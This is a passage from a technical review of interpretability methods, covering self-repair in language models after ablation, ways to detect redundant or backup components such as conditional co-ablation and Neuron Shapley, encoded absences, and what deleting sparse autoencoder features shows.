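Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts respond to the dose. They looked at individual directions in which a neuron or part of an attention head writes. A direction's contribution, E, is how far the model's margin for the right verdict falls when its activity is replaced with the value from the partner statement. A negative E means that the direction works against the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, contributions roughly follow a straight line:

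E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the signal affects it. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the signal weakens, and the paper calls the direction a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes the signal on. The fitted values for two neurons, both counterweights, give the following contributions in logits:

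| Neuron in | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

The Qwen neuron pushes against the correct verdict with or without the core's signal. Removing that signal makes the neuron's contribution 1.16 logits less negative, which a researcher could mistake for the neuron taking over the core's function.

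Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 fit the law by the paper's criterion, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion requires only that γ differ reliably from zero, which shows that the core affects a direction but not that the response is linear. In the simplest version of the fit, a straight line explained from 7% to 99% of the variance, depending on the direction. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsehood, so the 81 are not a random sample.

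A better test of the line used doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This result is good but not decisive, because a direction that contributed nothing until half of the signal had gone, and then rose steadily, would score about 0.83 on the same test. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out values about four times better than the fitted line, so the real responses bend a little. Beyond −1 they level off and the linear law no longer holds, so it does not cover the zero ablation in the example above.

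The weights provide separate evidence. The more closely the core's output lined up with what a later direction reads, the larger γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that γ reflects the network's weights and isn't an artefact of the intervention. But the same alignment predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts γ, so the relationship isn't specific to compensation.

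The law also held for seven of the ten later heads tested on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. Five of the others were backup name-movers.

### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models of different sizes on the same indirect-object task. The models were trained on the same data in the same order. Deleting a fixed number of heads would damage some models more than others, so they matched the deleted heads' direct contribution across models. The harm is again the deficit minus released suppression, the backup response and normalization.

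At a deficit of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up the whole loss and ended about 0.05 above its original score. Pythia-12B was left with about 0.38 of the 0.5 as harm. At a deficit of about 0.8, measured on new sentences, all six models can be compared:

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
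| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

On this task, larger models compensate less. The three smallest models repair all of the damage, while the three largest repair less than half. Most of the drop occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

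Part of the reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model, a quarter of its final value, but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correcting this later. When the researchers read out a prediction after each layer, the four smaller models did overshoot, while the two largest were most confident at the end.

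The evidence for this explanation is limited. Overshoot and suppression tended to develop together during training, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when the right name is compared with the whole vocabulary instead of with the other name.

The backup response also shrinks in larger models, but they still have backup heads. In Pythia-12B, attention heads outside the deleted and copy-suppression groups added a net 0.07 logits after the deletion, but freezing the 34 heads that responded most helpfully raised the harm by 0.30. Other heads may have cancelled much of the benefit by changing in the opposite direction. In Pythia-1B, by contrast, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response from attention heads.

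Freezing that one head in Pythia-1B raised the harm by only 0.10, although the head had apparently supplied nearly all of the repair. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm to 0.815, slightly more than the deficit. Apparently the two kinds of compensation can replace each other. The suppression heads suppress the name's score as much as before when the backup restores it, and suppress it less when the backup can't. The table therefore shows which parts did the repairing in one run, and another part might have done it if those had been unavailable.

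The OPT models, another open family, show a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieving heads by storing their weights at low precision. The share of the resulting deficit that remained uncompensated rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest. In the Pythia models it rose from 55% to 91%, though not steadily.

### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts seem to conflict. Ahmad and colleagues attribute self-repair to counterweights that were already active, while Gupta and colleagues find a backup response that is often larger than the release of suppression. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lowered the intact model's score by only 0.41 logits, so even if they had stopped completely, that would explain less than half of the 0.97 logits of repair.

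Much of the conflict arises because the studies classify their findings differently. Under the law, a counterweight is any direction with a negative γ, whether or not it opposes the right answer in the intact model. Most researchers would call the Mistral neuron in the earlier table a backup, because it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict once the core's signal is gone. The law counts it as a counterweight because the core's signal normally cancels what the neuron would contribute. Gupta and colleagues classify by which part of the model changed, so their backup response can include neurons like this one, as well as MLP layers that erase less.

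A network's weights stay the same during an ablation, so every response to one is in some sense already present in them. Researchers could still disagree about whether some parts stay inactive until a signal falls below a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. The single backup head in Pythia-1B would be a good place to test it, by weakening the retrieving heads step by step and seeing whether the backup head responds gradually or all at once.

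Compensation may take one general form, but it includes at least two behaviors, since a part can either oppose the right answer less or support it more. McDougall and colleagues' comparison of negative and backup heads also suggests two mechanisms.

The studies also differ on how much of the repair comes from normalization. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the partner's value, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion usually does, and they say their limit doesn't carry over to deletions. In the Pythia table, where the heads were deleted or weakened, normalization supplies between 3% and 18% of the repair.

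### Other models and tasks

The trend with size was measured only in models of at most 12 billion parameters, using sentences built from 30 templates and one trained model of each size. The error bars describe variation between prompts, so they can't show whether Pythia-1B would still rely on a single backup head if it were trained again. The two families agree on the direction of the trend, but their results don't agree closely enough to predict how much a far larger model would compensate.

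Size alone doesn't determine how much a model compensates. When McGrath and colleagues deleted a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model during factual recall, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Pythia-6.9B, which is about as large, made up for 32% after losing attention heads on the indirect-object task. The models, the tasks and the sizes of the deletions all differ, so it isn't possible to tell which difference accounts for the gap.

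Later training can change compensation too. Ahmad and colleagues compared the Mistral model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The responding directions restored 24 to 25% of the lost verdict margin in the base version and 8 to 11% in the finished model. Both percentages come from a one-word verdict, and neither these experiments nor the Pythia ones tested longer answers, where a model could also recover over several words.

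## When nothing changes, how can an unused concept be told from one with a backup?

Even a clean and complete deletion can leave behaviour unchanged, either because the network does not use the concept or because it has another way to get the same result. Suppose a network holds a concept in two copies, A and B, and a later part responds if either copy is active (a logical OR). Another part, C, is also active but has no connection to the output.

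| Deleted | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting A and B together shows that the network uses at least one of them. Deleting A, B or C alone gives the same result each time, so a researcher who tests only single deletions might conclude that the network uses none of the three, and would have no reason to try A and B as a pair.

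### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablation systematically misses redundant causes. Ablation relies on a counterfactual account of causation, in which A caused the output if the output would have been different without A. Philosophers have long known that this account has problems when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, which is called overdetermination, the bottle would have broken without either one, so neither throw counts as a cause. If Suzy's rock hits first and breaks the bottle, which is called preemption, her throw still doesn't count as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

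The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small are an example of preemption, because they have most of their effect only when the main name-movers are removed. Overdetermination would require several parts acting at once, with the extra ones adding almost nothing, perhaps because the part they feed into is already at its maximum. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parts with the same function usually add up, so deleting any one of them makes a measurable difference.

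Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes for the sake of a simple method, because networks may store some kinds of concept more redundantly than others. Ablation would then overlook those kinds more often, which would bias our picture of how networks work.

Mueller considers preemption the easier case because ablation can identify the primary part, and deleting that part then exposes the backup. This assumes that the backup only partly restores the output. If it restores the output fully, deleting either part alone has no total effect, so both look unused.

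### Freezing the suspected backup

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a test that handles preemption. We remove the suspected cause while holding any other facts we choose as they actually were. In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No choice of facts makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever Billy does.

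In a network, this amounts to deleting a part while freezing its suspected backup. Here are the results for a part A in three situations:

| Test | A is unused | A has a silent backup | A has an active duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | No change | No change | No change |
| Delete A and freeze the other part | No change | Output fails | No change |
| Delete A and the other part | No change | Output fails | Output fails |

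Freezing stops an inactive backup from turning on when A is ablated, which reveals A's contribution. It doesn't help with a duplicate that was already active, because the duplicate keeps supplying the output at its usual level.

Halpern's definition treats duplicates as a joint cause. If lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are. The definition also requires that no smaller part of a joint cause qualifies as a cause, which excludes irrelevant parts. Researchers need the same check after deleting several parts together, because if deleting ten parts destroys a behaviour, only two of them may be responsible.

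This treatment of duplicates is open to dispute. Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, count the lightning and the match each as a full cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls this family of definitions by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of attempts to improve on Pearl's original account. The answer can also depend on how detailed our description of the situation is. Halpern shows that if we add variables for whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become full causes. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat heads, neurons or directions as the parts of a network.

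### Interaction effects

We can measure redundancy by comparing a joint deletion with the two single ones. If the effect of a deletion is how far it lowers the output, the interaction of A and B is

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.0. It falls to 2.8 without A, to 2.9 without B and to 1.0 without both. The effects are 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, so the interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. Most of the joint loss therefore appears only when both concepts are deleted together.

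An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. A negative interaction means they overlap, as when the output needs both parts. If the output is 1 and deleting either part or both reduces it to 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

A positive interaction can also come from the choice of measurement, even when neither part is a backup for the other. Suppose the logit difference is 2.5, and A and B each contribute 1.5 to it. Deleting one leaves 1.0, and deleting both leaves −0.5. In logits, the effects are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0, so the interaction is zero. But the model still gets the answer right after either deletion alone and gets it wrong after both, so in accuracy the effects are 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is 1. It is therefore safer to compute interactions from logits than from accuracy.

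If a concept has three copies, testing every pair isn't enough, because deleting any two leaves a third that still works. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every possible set isn't feasible, so researchers need a way to choose which heads to delete together.

### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The usual shortcut is to score each part in the intact model by how active it is, how sensitive the output is to it, or how much harm deleting it alone does. Gong and colleagues prove that such scores can't always separate a backup from an irrelevant part. Their counterexample comes down to a single formula:

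output = q + (1 − q)·b

Here q is 1 while the primary part works and 0 once it is deleted, and b, the backup's activity, is 1. Another part, n, has an activity of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero and the output is 1 whatever b is. The backup and n have the same activity, the output has zero sensitivity to both, and deleting either one changes nothing, so any score built from these three measurements must be the same for both. Once the primary part is removed, q is 0 and the output equals b. Deleting the backup then reduces the output to zero, while deleting n still changes nothing.

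The proof covers only scores that measure one part at a time. It doesn't rule out methods that compare parts with each other or examine their weights. It also assumes the backup has no effect in the intact model. But the backups in GPT-2 small already contribute a little there, so a score computed on the intact model could detect them.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues therefore measure each part twice, before and after deleting the primary parts. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

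1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Delete each candidate part alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Delete the primary parts, which the researcher has to specify, and record the new logits.
4. With the primary parts still deleted, delete each candidate as well and measure the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

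A part scores zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally in both conditions. A backup scores high because its effect grows. The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. Researchers can therefore use the method without knowing the right answer.

Deleting parts of a model changes a candidate's effect on the logits by the sum of the candidate's interactions with every subset of those parts, including three-way and higher interactions. The method gets this sum from two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, without measuring each interaction separately. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, this took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

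The main test was whether the method could find the eight known backup name-movers among 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as the primary parts. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking based on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Deleting each head alone in the intact model | 0.603 |
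| The best intact-model score, a gradient method | 0.665 |
| Each head's effect after the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| The same before-and-after comparison, using gradients | 0.938 |

The last two rows are almost equal, so comparing the two conditions matters much more than how each effect is measured. Because few of the heads are backups, a high ROC-AUC can still leave several false positives near the top of the list. Average precision penalizes those more heavily, and by that measure conditional co-ablation scored 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

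The benchmark somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues found these backups in much the same way. A score based on which heads fire together also reached 0.93, without taking into account what had been deleted.

As a control, Gong and colleagues first removed heads other than the name-movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in how much harm their removal did and in how far it shifted the model's output. With these sets as the primary parts, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than guessing. So not all damage of that size makes the backups' effects grow.

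A freezing test does not rely on the list of known backups. After Gong and colleagues deleted the name-movers, freezing the method's eight top-ranked heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the deletion lowered it by only 0.03, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread. Freezing the known backups lowered it by 0.57, less than the 0.90, so the method's top eight probably include compensating heads that the original list left out.

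The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests with four kinds of primary head, including induction heads, and froze the candidates one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. The method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), so the ranking is little help in identifying which individual heads compensate. The measurement may be part of the problem, because freezing one backup has little effect if another can take its place.

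When deleting a concept has changed nothing, the researcher can specify that concept as the primary set and look for parts whose effects grow after it is deleted. If some do, and matched deletions of other things don't produce the same growth, the concept probably has a backup. If none do, the concept may be unused, or it may have several backups, any one of which is enough. For example, with three full copies, deleting one leaves two, and deleting either of those as well still changes nothing.

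### Other ways to find redundancy

Deleting parts one by one is slow in a large model. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once by multiplying the change a patch would make to each activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this method can miss a part whose direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later parts. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the effect through later parts is −1.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the method overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, at −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

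Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that offsets a part's effect reveals the part's larger direct effect. GradDrop was the best intact-model score in the comparison above. It helps find a primary part whose loss the network would repair, but it doesn't activate a backup that is inactive in the intact model. They also recommend checking the top-ranked parts with real patches to remove false positives. A real patch measures the total effect, so this check would discard any part whose loss the network repairs completely.

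They also suggest patching random subsets of the low-scoring parts, which is a more useful check for finding duplicates. A subset containing half of these parts has about a one in four chance of including both members of any given pair.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) takes this further by averaging each part's effect over many partly deleted networks. This amounts to adding parts to an empty network in random order and crediting each with the improvement it makes when added. In the OR example, whichever copy is added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so both average 0.5, while the irrelevant part gets 0. The scores therefore distinguish duplicates from unused parts, but they don't show which parts are redundant, because two independent parts that each add 0.5 would get the same scores.

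Ghorbani and Zou tried the method on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Deleting the ten highest-scoring filters lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and deleting twenty lowered it to 8%. Deleting twenty random filters made no difference. An exact calculation would require testing every possible subset of filters, so they sample random orders of deletion and skip networks that are too damaged to work. Skipping those networks could hide large groups of duplicates, since each member of such a group matters only when all the others are gone.

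Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for duplicates by patching in both directions. Noising starts from a run on a normal input and replaces a part's activity with its value from an altered input. Denoising starts from the altered run and restores the part's normal activity. The two give different results depending on how a later part combines its inputs:

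| How two inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | Output fails | No change |
| OR: needs either | No change | Output recovers |
| ADDER: adds them up | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

Most searches for circuits use only noising, so they can miss some or all of the connections in an OR. Chen and colleagues search with both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing one OR connection had little effect, as expected. On the indirect-object task, the OR connections into a part came almost entirely from parts with the same function, while AND connections usually came from parts with different functions.

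The classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some connections whose effects merely add up will be labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches return about the same number of connections, but this convention doesn't guarantee the right labels. They also acknowledge that their more complete circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, so the benefit is mainly in understanding.

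Denoising can also miss a silent backup, because it restores the activity that a part had in the normal run, and a silent backup had none. Mueller suggests injecting high activity into inactive parts as well as deleting active ones. This could reveal a silent backup, but it could also activate a pathway that the network never uses.

Finally, researchers can delete what the copies have in common. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units compute explicit logical combinations. One unit in the first layer distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Deleting this unit's output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction of that output from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much harm as removing a random direction, because it also removed other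 units' contributions along it. Oskin concludes that ablating single units in a redundant network systematically understates their importance.

The factor of 148 may be too high, since the random direction probably carried less activity before it was removed. Oskin also deleted the logical units in every layer at once, which raised the loss by 5.16 nats. Deleting them one layer at a time raised it by about 3.5 nats in total. The difference suggests redundancy between layers, but deleting the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the increase may come from general damage.

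These methods differ widely in cost and in what they can miss:

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting every pair | 10,296 joint deletions for 144 heads | Concepts with three or more copies |
| Conditional co-ablation | Two runs per candidate, plus two | Backups that cover for one another |
| GradDrop | Two forward passes, one backward pass, and another backward pass per layer | Silent backups |
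| Neuron Shapley | Thousands of samples for each filter, even in a small image network | Which parts duplicate each other |
| Noising and denoising | About twice the cost of one search | Silent backups |
| Deleting a shared direction | One deletion, once the direction is known | Copies in other directions or layers |

### When patching and ablation disagree

A part of a network may control the output when researchers patch it, yet seem unnecessary when they delete it. A backup is one explanation, but Khemais (2026) shows in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the same pattern can occur in a network where no part responds to the loss of another.

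The theory concerns a network that adds up contributions and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose three parts each contribute 1 on one input, the donor, and −0.5 on another, the receiver. The rest of the network adds 0.5 on both. The total is 3.5 for the donor and −1 for the receiver.

| Change to the run on the receiver | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Negative |
| One part patched from the donor | 0.5 | Positive |
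| One part deleted | −0.5 | Negative |
| All three parts deleted | 0.5 | Positive |

Patching a part moves its contribution from −0.5 to 1, a change of 1.5, while deleting it moves the contribution to 0, a change of only 0.5. In general, patching measures the difference between a part's contributions on two inputs, while deletion measures its contribution on one of them. Either can be larger. Someone testing these parts one at a time would conclude that each controls the decision if they patched them, but that none matters if they deleted them.

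Each deletion raises the score by 0.5 regardless of what else is missing, so the interaction is zero and this isn't redundancy in that sense, although Khemais calls it redundancy. The parts look dispensable because one deletion doesn't push the total past zero. A large patching effect and a small ablation effect therefore don't establish that a part has a backup. Measuring the interaction in logits would separate the two explanations.

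Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task. In these models, later parts do respond to earlier ones. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions tended to be worse when deleting one part changed another part's output more (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 ablations seemed to show a cut-off between those the theory could predict and those it couldn't, but this disappeared in the other 25.

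### Dependence on a concept's absence

A concept can also seem unused because the network relies on its absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence, defining it as a case where a concept's presence lowers a neuron's activity. A neuron can encode an absence by combining a negative connection from whatever detects the concept with a positive input from something else.

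They trained a small network to say whether an image contains a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" received positive input from pixels of other colours and negative input from the green detector. A simplified version of that output is 1 − 2g, where g is the detector's activity:

| Image | g | Output, intact | Output, g set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No green pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green pixel | 1 | −1 | 1 |

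The network needs the detector to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. On images without a green pixel, deleting the detector does nothing because its activity is already zero, so testing only those images would wrongly suggest that "no green pixel" doesn't depend on it. The dependence shows up on images that contain a green pixel. Mean ablation might also reveal it. If half of the reference images contain a green pixel, the average of g is 0.5, and substituting that value on a green-free image lowers the output from 1 to 0.

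Encoded absences also occur in networks trained on ordinary photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activity from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. The pattern was the same in ResNet-50 and weaker in a vision transformer. In the examples they examined, units that respond to one dog breed were often suppressed by features of a similar breed.

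A network trained to ignore a concept when it is present may still depend on the concept's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained models to classify skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalised the models for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The corrected models still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. They recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when a patch was added.

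Hesse and colleagues also penalised the models for using the patch as evidence against malignancy. Average accuracy on images without patches rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data, and they conclude that the bias is gone. But adding a patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. Tests only on images without patches would not have revealed this dependence.

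## What does deleting a sparse autoencoder feature show?

Researchers need labelled examples of a concept to find it with a probe, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from the activations alone, without labels. Researchers name the features afterward by looking at the text or images that activate them. This lets them find concepts they weren't looking for, but a feature's name may not describe everything the feature carries, and other features may carry the same concept.

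### How an SAE is built and edited

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for each feature, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

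The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs replace the second term with a hard limit. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs, most with between 4,000 and 65,000 features. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active features at a time.

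The reconstruction ĥ of an activation h is never perfect, so h = ĥ + e, where e is the error. Subtracting a feature's term f·d from the original activation, h′ = h − f·d, deletes the feature but leaves the other features and the error in place. Passing on the reconstruction without the feature would also remove e, so a change in behaviour could come from either loss. Setting a feature to zero is less artificial than zeroing an attention head, because most features are already zero on most tokens. But the remaining combination of features may still be one the model never produces.

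Any part of a concept that is in the error term e will remain, however many features researchers delete. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B, the normalised squared error was 0.21.

### How a concept survives the loss of its feature

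A concept can also remain in other features after one is deleted. In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Deleting either feature leaves "starts with L" intact for the words the other responds to. This kind of splitting is fairly easy to spot because both features are obviously connected to the letter.

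Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when a word starts with S, and the second is 1 when the word is "short". Then "snake" gives (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). One dictionary has a feature for each number. Both features are active on "short" at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary gives the "short" feature the direction (1, 1)/√2 and switches the "starts with S" feature off on that word. The "short" feature alone then reconstructs (1, 1) at strength 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

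In that second dictionary, deleting the "starts with S" feature has no effect on "short":

| Word | Activation | Strength of "starts with S" | Feature deleted | Its whole direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| short | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

A researcher who tested the deletion on "short" would see no change and might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter to spell the word. Deleting the "short" feature would cause the opposite mistake, because it gives (0, 0) and so removes the first letter too, even though the feature is named only for the word.

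Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using the same two concepts. One feature in layer 3 identified words starting with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81) but stayed off for "short", while a second feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active. The second feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the second feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than deleting any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

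Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial activations built from four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly dominates.

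Removing a concept can require suppressing many more features than are needed to detect it. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports that in audio models, 10 to 150 of a sparse autoencoder's 6,144 features captured most of the information needed for two-way distinctions such as clean versus noisy speech, but removing task information completely required suppressing about 2,000.

### Deleting the feature for a single word

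In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to one word and its variants, so it was clear which word each deletion should affect. They studied six models and three families of SAEs, each trained by a different group with its own methods. They deleted each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in its word's logit. As controls, they deleted other features of similar strength.

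The main results cover every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, or 208 layers. In 178 of them, deleting single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B.

Most of the effects were small. Deleting a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.52 for numbers and digits but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Deletions in late layers lowered the logit most, while deletions in early layers mainly disturbed the layers that followed.

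The logit is also only the score for that word coming next, so it is a narrow measure of whether the model depends on the word. If a feature is active because the model has just processed "dog", a lower score means that the model is less likely to repeat "dog", which may have no bearing on how well it processes the sentence. A single-word feature's direction also tends to resemble the model's vector for the word, so subtracting that direction might lower the score automatically. Cho and colleagues checked this with controls that had similar directions, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine settings.

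A second measurement varied widely across SAEs. Cho and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to the edited activation and ranked every word in the vocabulary. They then counted how often the deleted feature's word stayed within twice its original rank, with a somewhat looser limit for words near the top.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Word stayed within twice its rank |
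|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

With the LlamaScope SAEs, deleting a word's feature almost never moved the word far down the ranking. Cho and colleagues call this recovery and attribute it to compensation by other features. But they read the ranking from the layer they edited, before any later layer could affect it, so it isn't self-repair. Either the rest of the activation already encoded the word, or the deleted feature had never encoded much of it.

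The LlamaScope SAEs come from different models than the others, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the model. The two rows for Gemma-3-1B are better evidence because the model is the same. The word kept its rank 91% of the time with one family of SAEs and 68% with the other. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should recheck a causal claim whenever they switch SAEs. They couldn't identify the cause of the difference. A controlled comparison of two activation functions, the rules that determine when a feature switches on, gave a difference in the opposite direction to the one between families. The remaining possible causes are the training data, the dictionary size and other details of training.

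### Deleting the features for a task

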